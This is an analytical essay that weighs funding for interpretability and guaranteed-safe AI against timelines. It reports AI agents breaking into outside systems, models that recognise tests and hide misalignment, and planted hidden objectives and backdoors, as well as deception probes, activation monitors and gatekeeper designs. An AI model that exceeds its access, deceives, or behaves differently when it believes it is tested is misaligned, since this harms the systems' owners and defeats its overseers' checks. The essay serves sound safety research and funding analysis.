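An interpretability tool can get through the last two stages fairly quickly if it works on a model that already exists. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input and flags a pattern associated with, say, deception. The developer can add a probe without changing the model's weights, test it on stored conversations first, and turn it off if it raises too many false alarms.

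A design that needs a new training run is a bigger commitment, because the developer has to reserve computing that could have gone to the next product, without knowing whether the result will be as capable. If the design is also a new kind of system, other people have to change what they do. For guaranteed-safe AI, someone must write the specification and the world model, and customers or regulators must learn what a certificate covers.

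Lead time depends on the product as much as on the agenda. A company could add the Scientist AI guardrail to an agent it already has, though someone would still have to train the predictor. In ARIA's account of its change of plan, Dalrymple gave shorter timelines as a reason to apply verification tools to information technology, which provides much faster feedback than the physical control systems the programme first targeted. A verified firewall could well be ready before anyone has fully reverse-engineered a large language model.

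Adoption can take longer than the research did. Dalrymple points out that DARPA, the US defence research agency, proved a decade ago that formally verified software can be meaningfully secure. Yet in November 2025 a verified firewall for systems such as power grids was still only his leading idea for a demonstration. Cost may explain part of the delay, and he thinks AI could bring that cost down.

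Splitting lead time into stages also shows which ones money can shorten. Suppose an interpretability tool needs two more years of research, one of engineering and half a year for adoption. Starting in December 2026, it would be in use by mid-2030. A new design that needs three years of research, two of engineering and two for adoption would be in use at the end of 2033. Doubling its research staff might at best halve the research stage and bring the date forward to mid-2032, which is still too late for a 2031 deadline. To meet that deadline, its backers would also have to overlap the stages, for example by negotiating with developers while the engineers are still working.

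### The chance of arriving in time

Real lead times are as uncertain as deadlines, so the useful quantity is the chance that an agenda is ready by each date. "Ready" here means that developers are using a method that works well enough. The chance that the agenda arrives in time is then a sum over the possible deadlines:

P(in time) = Σ P(deadline is d) × P(ready by d, if the deadline is d)

The condition at the end matters because the two uncertainties may be linked. If the deadline comes early, AI must have improved quickly, and it may have sped up safety research too.

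The table uses illustrative numbers, with the first set of deadline chances.

| Deadline | Chance of deadline | Interpretability ready | Contribution | New design ready | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 2031 | 40% | 40% | 16% | 15% | 6% |
| 2036 | 30% | 60% | 18% | 50% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | | 40% | | 21.6% |

If the deadline chances shift to 60%, 30% and 10% and readiness stays the same, interpretability's chance of arriving in time is 12 + 12 + 6 = 30%, and the new design's is 1.2 + 4.5 + 5 = 10.7%. The shift toward earlier deadlines reduces interpretability's chance by a quarter and the new design's by about half.

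One reading of these results is that short timelines favour agendas that are nearly ready. If the deadline is 2028, a funder gains little from a design with a 2% chance of being ready by then, however good it would be.

The other reading compares what extra funding would change. Suppose, again for illustration, that a grant would raise interpretability's readiness by 3, 4 and 3 percentage points at the three dates, and the new design's by 0, 3 and 12. With deadline chances of 30/40/30, the grant adds 3.4 points to interpretability's chance of arriving in time and 4.8 points to the new design's. The new design is then the better use of the grant, even though it is less likely to arrive in time. Most of its gain comes from the 2036 deadline, which leaves enough time for the research to change the outcome. With chances of 60/30/10, the gains are 3.3 points for interpretability and 2.1 for the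 new design, so interpretability is the better use.

So a funder who believes short timelines are more likely can still fund work that would help only in long ones. How much to give depends on how large the work's effect would be in long timelines and whether it has to start now. A project with a seven-year lead time and a deadline at the end of 2036 could start as late as the end of 2029, when the funder would know more.

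### Policy can move the deadline

All these calculations treat the deadline as set by technology, but governments and companies can change it. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. Pachocki also wants the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory.

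A delay would help the slower agendas a lot. If policy moved 20 percentage points of probability from 2028 to 2036, the chances would change from 60/30/10 to 40/30/30. Interpretability's chance of arriving in time would rise from 30% to 38%, and the new design's would nearly double, from 10.7% to 20.3%. Few research grants could raise either chance as much. Policy could also shorten lead time, since a rule that requires safety evidence gives developers a reason to adopt a method sooner.

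Slowing one project may not slow the field, however. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into outside systems. In August it added security restrictions to one model, Astra. Over the next week, its researchers used 59% less computing for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on Astra-class models, but more work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. A policy that restricts only the most advanced model, or only one company, may therefore push back the deadline by less time than the restriction lasts.

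Ammann has become less hopeful about timely international agreement, so a funder should estimate the probability of a slowdown and adjust the probability of each deadline to match. The AI Futures Project's dates especially need this adjustment because the project assumes no substantial slowdown.

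## Judge what interpretability can deliver

The chance that interpretability will be ready by a given date depends on what a funder counts as ready. Full reverse-engineering would mean understanding a network's computation well enough to predict what it will do in untested situations. Researchers can use partial tools to answer narrower questions, such as whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. AI companies already use partial tools, but nobody has come close to fully reverse-engineering a large language model.

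### Reading and changing one concept

When a language model processes a piece of text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe turns that list into a single score for one concept. To build a probe for deception, a researcher collects honest and deceptive answers, records the activations for each, and fits one weight per activation so that deceptive answers score high and honest ones score low. For activations x₁ to xₙ and a constant b,

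score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

This is the same kind of weighted sum that a neuron computes. The probe raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold the developer picks. Real probes have thousands of weights, but they still use very little compute compared with the model.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tested probes on Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B in situations such as concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. They still considered this too weak for a robust defence. One difficulty is that deception may be rare. If, for example, 100 of a million daily answers were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

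A company can cope with that by using the probe as a first filter, since it takes little compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes form the first layer, followed by a model that reviews what they flag, then more thorough automated investigation, then people. If the reviewer in the example dismissed 99% of the false alarms, about 100 a day would remain.

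It is harder to know whether a probe would catch the deception that matters most. Google DeepMind's interpretability team points out that a lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts about lying could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Better tests need examples that researchers can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field doesn't have enough of them. A model told to play a liar may have quite different activations from one that deceives to achieve a goal of its own.

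Researchers can also steer a model by changing its activations. They record the difference in activations between prompts that involve a concept and prompts that don't, then add or subtract that difference, called a steering vector, while the model runs. Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

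This is probably the best example of a partial tool helping with a real safety decision. The vector came from only one pair of contrasting prompts but worked at least as well as more elaborate methods. The 8% is an imprecise measure of the model's true behaviour, because steering removed only part of the test recognition, which would make the figure too low, and interfering with a network can have side effects that could make it too high.

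### Splitting activity into features

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that searches for concepts without labels. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites the list of activations x as a combination of a few of them:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a feature's direction, each f is how active that feature is, and b is again a constant. Training minimises the sum of the squared reconstruction error and a penalty λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ), where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty pushes most of the f values to zero. A researcher or another AI then names a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

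Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". He thinks even a small model may have a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them. The features also reconstruct the model's activations imperfectly, and any concept lost in the reconstruction error is missing from the features found. Smith's team sees no sign that this error is going away.

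After spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the team tested whether they helped with a practical task and published the results in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training examples. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, and probes built from a few readable autoencoder features did clearly worse. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The researchers had expected the feature-based probes to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because they would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

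The team moved most of its effort elsewhere as a result. But it still rates autoencoders highly for finding things that nobody was looking for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a person. A funder considering an autoencoder project should therefore ask what it might discover. If the applicant can already name the concept they want to find, a probe will probably detect it for less money.

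### Tracing a circuit

A list of features doesn't show how a network gets from a question to an answer. Anthropic (2025) describes circuit tracing as identifying features and then working out how they interact. In Amodei's example, someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers can test a proposed circuit by changing one feature and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

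Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a behaviour that matters for safety. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to harm-detecting features, which interact with a refusal feature and turn the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss. This is strong evidence that they found the main cause, but they present the work as preliminary, and it concerns one narrow behaviour in a small model.

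Doing the same for a whole network is much harder. Amodei expects millions of circuits, and people have traced only a small number. Smith's team adds that when a researcher switches off one component, others often compensate, which makes the test misleading. Agents are harder still to study, because their behaviour emerges over many steps and uses of outside tools. Even a perfect dictionary might not be enough. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that networks squeeze many features through a limited number of channels. This can create strong connections between features that never work together in practice, so somebody reading the weights like a program would see meaningless links.

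Some newer methods aim for less detail. The Jacobian lens estimates how small changes in activations at one layer affect the model's later output, and averages this over many texts. It uses the average to read out the concepts present at that layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. It could show that the concept "Texas" was present without explaining how the model arrived at it, which may be enough for a monitor.

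### Audits for hidden objectives

An audit combines these tools with ordinary questioning to find out what is wrong with a model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested auditing in a blind contest. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models (AIs that score answers during training) would rate highly, even when users would not want it. For example, after training on documents that described reward models as favoring recipes with chocolate, the model put chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong.

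Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed.

The three winning teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, so the contest can't separate the effects of the two. All four teams studied the same model, so the result gives no rate of false alarms on harmless models and is weak evidence of how often an audit would find a different flaw. It does show that people can uncover a hidden objective they were not told about, which nobody had demonstrated so clearly before.

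The best audit evidence from 2026 has similar limits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a modified model with the same neuron in the original. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which appear only after a particular trigger. But an auditor needs the original model to make the comparison, and researchers had planted these behaviours through extra training. A flaw that developed gradually during main training might be harder to isolate.

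Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A funder should give this finding some weight, because a developer who tested such a model only by asking it questions could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.

### Can interpretability ever be reliable?

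Amodei is optimistic about reaching his goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, mainly because interpretability has advanced quickly. When he wrote in April 2025, researchers could trace a model's reasoning and identify millions of its concepts, neither of which they could do a year earlier. He also mentions that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, so he isn't a neutral judge of its prospects.

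Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team, replied to this kind of optimism in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda mainly argues that a clean result means little unless the tool would have found any problem that existed. Current tools leave part of every network unexplained, and researchers can't show that nothing important is happening there. Nanda doesn't think studying behaviour alone would be reliable either, and recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

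Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and a scan catches 70% of deceptive models and never flags an honest one. If the scan finds nothing, the chance of deception falls to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.90), or about 3%. With a scan that catches 95%, it falls to about 0.6%. Even the weaker scan cuts the chance by about two thirds, which is a lot for a test that takes little effort. But nobody knows whether the true catch rate for a capable, deceptive model is 95%, 70% or 20%. Amodei's evidence of rapid progress doesn't address this part of Nanda's argument.

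In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that neural networks can be fully reverse-engineered, even in principle. They compare these networks with other complex systems such as the weather, which scientists understand through large-scale patterns rather than by following every molecule. A terabyte-sized model probably can't be compressed into an explanation a person could hold in mind. They add that years of work by talented researchers have produced few practical results. They would rather start from high-level patterns in a model's activity.

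The complexity argument is plausible, but it proves less than the title suggests. A safety check might need to explain only the few computations behind a dangerous decision, as Goel and colleagues did for wrong answers. The top-down research that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer also includes reading and steering concepts, which counts as interpretability under the usual broad definition. Their criticism is therefore a reason to move money between kinds of interpretability research, but only a weak reason to reduce the total.

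Smith's team reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It was disappointed by progress on full reverse-engineering and found that researchers easily fool themselves when they measure success by reconstruction error. It now wants every project to show results on a "proxy task", a test on current models whose result would change people's minds about a larger safety goal. The team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, but it claims that one more researcher will usually do more good on practical problems. It says it wants results within about ten years. A funder who gives a high probability to a deadline in 2028 or 2031 has even more reason to agree.

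Lindsey's December 2026 account of Anthropic's priorities narrows the disagreement further. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly. The team also helps investigate real incidents, such as attacks by Claude on outside computer systems, often to find out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. This change in priorities doesn't show that Anthropic will miss Amodei's 2027 goal, but if Anthropic meets it, it will probably do so mainly with partial tools.

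### Are single neurons readable after all?

The ambitious programme received some good news in October 2026, when Cammarata, of Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence that led it to autoencoders. Most neurons had seemed to respond to unrelated things, but Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found just 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

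Part of the change comes from a different definition of what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". A list of the texts that activate it would look random to somebody who hadn't followed its development. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on such choices and is only a rough guide.

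Researchers at Anthropic found something similar by looking at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already traced circuits through neurons without a dictionary.

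*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) tested whether short written descriptions of neurons are accurate. Given a description, an AI judge could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its activity with a simulation based on the description. The simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage, but only where the neuron was strongly active.

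Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in part of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. That would mean people need to read relatively few neurons to understand any one step. However, inneratom-ai (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that the number of neurons needed grows with model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it rises from about 14,000 per token (a word or part of a word) to about 286,000. If 2–4% of those 286,000 were unexplained, as Cammarata estimates for a different model, every token would involve about 5,700 to 11,400 unexplained neurons.

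These results make one obstacle to reverse-engineering look smaller than it did in 2025, but they don't remove the problems of self-repair, misleading connections or long agent tasks. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the field originally hoped to anticipate bad behaviour before anyone had seen it. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may not make that possible. Commercial interest is also high. OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. A funder might reasonably raise their estimate of the chance of full reverse-engineering by a few percentage points and wait for the independent tests of the 90% figure that inneratom-ai is preparing.

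### How confident a company can be today

Anthropic's own safety case, its *Risk Report* (August 2026), helps show how far current methods go. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects most of their behaviour. Only one of the four supporting arguments relies on an assessment of the current models themselves. The other three concern earlier models, deliberately harmful training experiments and the way Anthropic trained the current models. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

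METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and based only on the report, so they didn't test any interpretability tools. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

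The reviewers' reasoning should worry anyone who expects a deadline soon, because it relies on limited capabilities, and that protection will be gone by the time a safety method is most needed. If interpretability could already rule out hidden misalignment, a company would not have to depend on limited capabilities.

### What a funder should record

Probes can already serve as a first filter in monitoring, and steering can reduce the effect of a model recognizing that it is being tested. Researchers can also use both to investigate incidents. Audits can find some planted objectives. Researchers cannot use any of these methods to certify that a model is safe.

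**By the end of 2028**, several companies could be routinely monitoring reasoning that their models don't write down, and audits that use a model's internals could have proved better than audits that don't. Each seems more likely than not. A scan that reliably detects most serious problems in the newest models is much less likely by then, perhaps 5–10%. That figure is a judgement, and someone who finds the neuron results more convincing could defend 15%. Any calculation should keep it separate from the chance of useful partial tools, because the average of the two would not be the probability of either.

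**What would change the estimate.** A larger blind audit of many models, some of them harmless, would be most informative. All the auditors would have the same training data, but only half would have access to the models' internals. If the auditors with access found every flaw in 20 flawed models, a funder could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 14% of flaws of that kind. Getting that figure below 1% would take about 300 flawed models without a miss. If both groups did equally well, the case for spending more on interpretability audits would be considerably weaker.

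## Judge what guaranteed-safe AI can deliver

Engineers have proved that a small operating-system core and a compiler work as their designers intended. Nobody has proved that a general-purpose AI will behave safely among people, and critics doubt that anyone can. How close guaranteed-safe AI can come to such a proof depends less on proof techniques than on how well people can describe the world in which the AI acts.

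### A gatekeeper for a heated tank

A small example shows how the specification, the world model and the verifier fit together. Suppose an AI controls the heater of a chemical tank. The specification is that the tank must stay at or below 100 degrees. The world model gives the temperature one minute later:

next temperature = current temperature + heating + disturbance

The disturbance, such as sunlight, adds at most 1 degree. The AI proposes an amount of heating, and a gatekeeper between the AI and the heater carries out the proposal only if the verifier can prove that the tank will meet the specification. At 96 degrees, the verifier has to prove that 96 + heating + 1 is at most 100. The gatekeeper therefore permits up to 3 degrees of heating and blocks anything more, and nobody needs to know why the AI proposed a particular amount.

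At 100 degrees the same rule gives –1, so the tank also needs a cooler that can remove at least 1 degree a minute. Without one, the gatekeeper could have no safe action to permit. For this kind of reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want every such system to have a trustworthy backup. A self-driving car, for example, can't just switch off its controller in traffic.

Many guarantees are weaker than a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. Levels 6 and 7 are searches that would cover every possible input if they ran forever. Only the top three levels give what they call strong guarantees. At level 8 the verifier can measure how much it has left unchecked, at level 9 it gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read. Their definition of guaranteed-safe AI also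 includes some weaker guarantees, so a funder should ask applicants which level they expect to reach.

### How the tank can overheat anyway

Suppose the true disturbance is 2 and the tank is at 96 degrees. If the AI selects heating of 3, the gatekeeper permits it because the proof is valid under the world model. The tank then reaches 101 because that model understates the disturbance.

The specification can be wrong as well. If the chemical starts to break down at 98 degrees, a tank at 99 meets the specification and still causes an accident. The proof can also be faulty. If a bug made the verifier ignore the disturbance, the gatekeeper would permit heating of 4, and an ordinary disturbance of 1 would take the tank to 101.

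Errors in proofs are the easiest to prevent. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program of a few hundred lines can check a formal proof, and experts can inspect a program that short very closely. No program can check the specification in the same way, because someone who knows the chemical has to notice that 100 is the wrong number.

To fix the model, engineers must either measure the disturbance better or assume a larger one. Assuming a larger one makes the AI less useful. At 96 degrees, the permitted heating falls from 3 to 2 if they allow for a disturbance of 2, and to zero if they allow for 4.

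Small model errors also add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a proof that covers n steps gives a real-world chance of safety of at least

(1 – ε)ⁿ

With one-minute steps and an ε of 1 in 10,000, that is about 87% for a single day. With an ε of 1 in a million, it is 99.9% for a day but only 59% for a year. These are lower limits, since a wrong model won't always overheat the tank. But no proof can supply the value of ε, so somebody has to justify it another way.

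Monitoring can catch some model errors in time. If the tank warms by 1.5 degrees in a minute at 80 degrees with the heater off, the model is wrong, and the backup can take over well before the tank reaches 100 degrees. Monitoring helps much less if the first sign of the error is the jump to 101.

### Verified software

Proofs have worked best for software, because a program's behaviour is much easier to describe exactly than a tank's surroundings. Its world model consists mainly of assumptions about the program's inputs and what an attacker can do. In DARPA's work a decade ago, verified components withstood sustained attack on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board.

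The main obstacle has been the amount of labor required. Ammann reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, an operating-system core used in that work, took about 27 person-years, or roughly one person-year per 340 lines. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. At seL4's rate, a program of a million lines would need about 2,900 person-years, and probably more, because proof effort has grown faster than program size. Verification should take less labor now that language models can write some verified programs from a specification alone.

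Testing and expert review take less effort than proofs but miss some flaws. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A proof can rule out a whole class of such flaws if the specification covers them.

Even perfect proofs would leave attackers other ways in. Ammann excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels from the claim that verification can favour defenders. By the estimates she cites, attacks that don't rely on phishing, other trickery or compromised suppliers account for only 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs for those systems were valid, but the models behind them were incomplete, as in the example of the tank with a disturbance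 of 2.

### What ARIA is building now

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme runs until the end of 2027, and its technical aims address all three kinds of error. Ammann describes four strands of work on tools:

- Theorists are designing a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. Existing modelling languages usually handle only some of these.
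- Engineers are building a database in which many AI agents can work on models and proofs at once. It should accept a theorem only if a valid proof comes with it.
- Other teams are working on ways for people to write and audit specifications. As AI takes over the proofs, most of what people must still take on trust will be in the specifications and assumptions.
- Social scientists are studying who should decide how much risk is acceptable, and how an outsider can know that a proof describes the system actually in use.

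The programme also funds applications. In May 2026 it opened a £20 million call for three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Possible targets include the network defences of critical infrastructure, the software that runs AI models, and proof checkers. In each eight-week cycle, the teams build and verify software for six weeks, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the result and choosing a harder target. If the projects started on schedule in September, the first cycle ended in late October.

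This design makes sense because a red team can expose a bad specification or model, which a proof checker can't. But a week of attacks by one team is a weak test compared with years of use.

### Verified control of a physical system

Control engineers routinely write specifications for robots, drones and medical devices, such as a rule that a drone must stay inside a safe region. Proofs about these systems depend on a model of the physical surroundings, so they may not hold in practice if that model is inaccurate.

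Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, illustrates this with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%, which is a worthwhile improvement but far from a guarantee. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal methods without offering a proof that the cars won't crash.

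When the controller is a neural network, there are usually too many possible states to check one by one. One promising method is to look for a certificate, a mathematical object that implies safety and is much easier to check than to find. Ammann wants AI to search for these certificates. For the tank, a certificate could be a formula for how far the temperature is below 100 degrees, with a proof that no permitted action makes that difference negative.

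There is little evidence from working systems, and that may not change for some time. ARIA dropped a planned second call for physical applications when it turned to cybersecurity, though its existing projects could finish. In one, a team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. Arb Research lists only five outputs for the whole agenda in the year to November 2025. One is *SafePlanBench*, by Martinez Suñé and Tan, a benchmark for applying guaranteed-safe methods to agents built on language models. Such benchmarks are worth funding if they report how often the gatekeeper blocks useful actions as well as harmful ones, because a gatekeeper that blocks everything would get a perfect safety score.

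### General AI in the open world

The most ambitious goal is a limit on the harm a general AI could do while talking to people, writing code and using the internet. Both the specification and the model are much harder to write for this goal.

"Harm" has no agreed formal definition, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on a great many facts. Simple substitutes for a definition tend to fail when a capable AI searches for ways around them. In a discussion of their paper, one commenter asked what specification would let an AI radically change someone's ideas without driving them insane, and feared that an AI bound by a sufficiently cautious specification would do nothing. A defender of the approach agreed that paralysis was "the most likely failure mode", but argued that people could specify some valuable tasks without causing it, such as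 having robots install solar panels without hurting animals or damaging buildings, and talk to people only from a script. That is a good answer for solar panels, but it doesn't cover the general assistants that companies already sell.

Dickson and Greenblatt, two of the four critics whom Arb Research lists, focus their criticism on the world model. Dickson points out that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists at Google needed years to map a millionth of a human brain. If proving that a DNA sequence is harmless requires simulating a human body, nobody will produce such a proof soon.

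A reader of Dickson's essay replied that the proposal was narrower, since a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens needs a list of sequences, not a simulated person. The reader is right about that machine, which would be useful. But the screening system that Dalrymple and colleagues propose would have to verify that a sequence's overall risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson's objection still applies to that system, because a list doesn't cover a pathogen that nobody has seen before.

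Greenblatt raised a more general objection in another discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, calling a sufficiently predictive, readable world model "very likely to be totally unworkable", even with vast amounts of AI labour. For example, when an AI submits code, the gatekeeper must decide whether the code exploits an unknown flaw in another program. The gatekeeper has to block both attacks and ordinary code unless its world model can distinguish them, which probably requires a model nearly as intelligent as the AI.

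Skalse, one of the paper's two lead authors, answered that a model only has to predict what the specification mentions. Cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. A proof that an AI will never tamper with a particular sensor might not need a very detailed model either. Greenblatt replied that conventional tools can already check many of these cases, and that in the others the variables that matter for safety can depend on almost anything.

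Skalse's answer seems convincing where engineers can limit the ways an AI affects the world, and Greenblatt's objection where they can't. In the tank example, if the AI can only set the heater, a model of heat is enough. If it can also send messages, it might persuade an operator to turn off the cooler, so the model has to include the operator. Dalrymple and colleagues would handle people by listing everything they might do and requiring the proof to hold in every case. For example, if the operator might turn off the cooler for ten minutes, the gatekeeper would have to keep the tank at or below 90 degrees. That works for one operator with one switch, but for an AI with access to the whole internet, the list would be so long that the gatekeeper would approve hardly any action.

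Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that modelling an AI's surroundings, as guaranteed-safe AI requires, may be easier than understanding the AI itself, as interpretability tries to do. They point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Outside games, though, the surroundings include people and other AIs, and could easily be harder to model than the AI is to understand. Dalrymple and colleagues call which is easier an empirical question.

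### Would anyone use it?

A design that works must still compete with AI that has no gatekeeper. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to build verified software but argues that this is no substitute for safety work on general AI, partly because it would be uncompetitive. Proponents reply that verifying each new AI should be fairly cheap once people have written good specifications and built the tools. This answers the worry about cost but not about capability, since customers may prefer an assistant that can do things nobody knows how to verify.

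The original plan for Safeguarded AI relied on governments to solve this problem. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. Ammann now thinks timely agreement is less likely, so her May 2026 plan aims to make society more resilient instead. ARIA also says on its programme page that rapid progress had disproved an earlier hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper around one company's model doesn't restrict a similar model that anyone can download.

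Verified infrastructure needs less international agreement, because it makes a power company harder to attack whatever other countries do. AI agents broke into outside systems in the past year, so a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* seems to go too far in calling better software security "not really an AI safety agenda". But secure software protects people only from attacks through software, and an AI could also persuade or deceive people, or make itself indispensable.

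Suppose, for illustration, that a gatekeeper for general AI has a 10% chance of being ready in time and would prevent 80% of the risk if everyone used it. With a 50% chance of agreement, it removes an expected 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 4% of the risk. With a 10% chance of agreement, it removes 0.8%. If verified infrastructure has a 60% chance of being ready, a 40% chance of wide use, and would prevent 5% of the risk, it removes 1.2% with or without an agreement. The lower chance of agreement therefore cuts the combined reduction from 5.2% to 2% and raises verified infrastructure's share of it from 23% to 60%.

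On these numbers the agenda is still worth funding, but it is a weaker hedge than its founders intended. It no longer offers much protection if interpretability fails and companies release general AI agents anyway. A funder who expects a strong international agreement, or can help bring one about, should value gatekeepers more highly.

### Estimates to carry forward

A funder should estimate a separate probability of success for each goal of guaranteed-safe AI, because a single probability that it "works" would hide most of the important differences between them. The figures below are judgements, and they assume that AI keeps getting better at writing proofs and that no international agreement requires gatekeepers.

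| Goal | In use by end of 2028 | In use by end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified software protecting several critical systems, with AI writing most of the proofs | 65% | 85% |
| An AI controlling a bounded physical system through a gatekeeper, in commercial service | 15% | 40% |
| A useful limit on the harm from a general AI agent in the open world | Under 1% | 2–3% |

The bottom row is the relevant one for judging whether this agenda could replace a reliable scan of a model's internals. A funder can use the top row in a calculation only after multiplying it by the share of the risk that secure software would remove.

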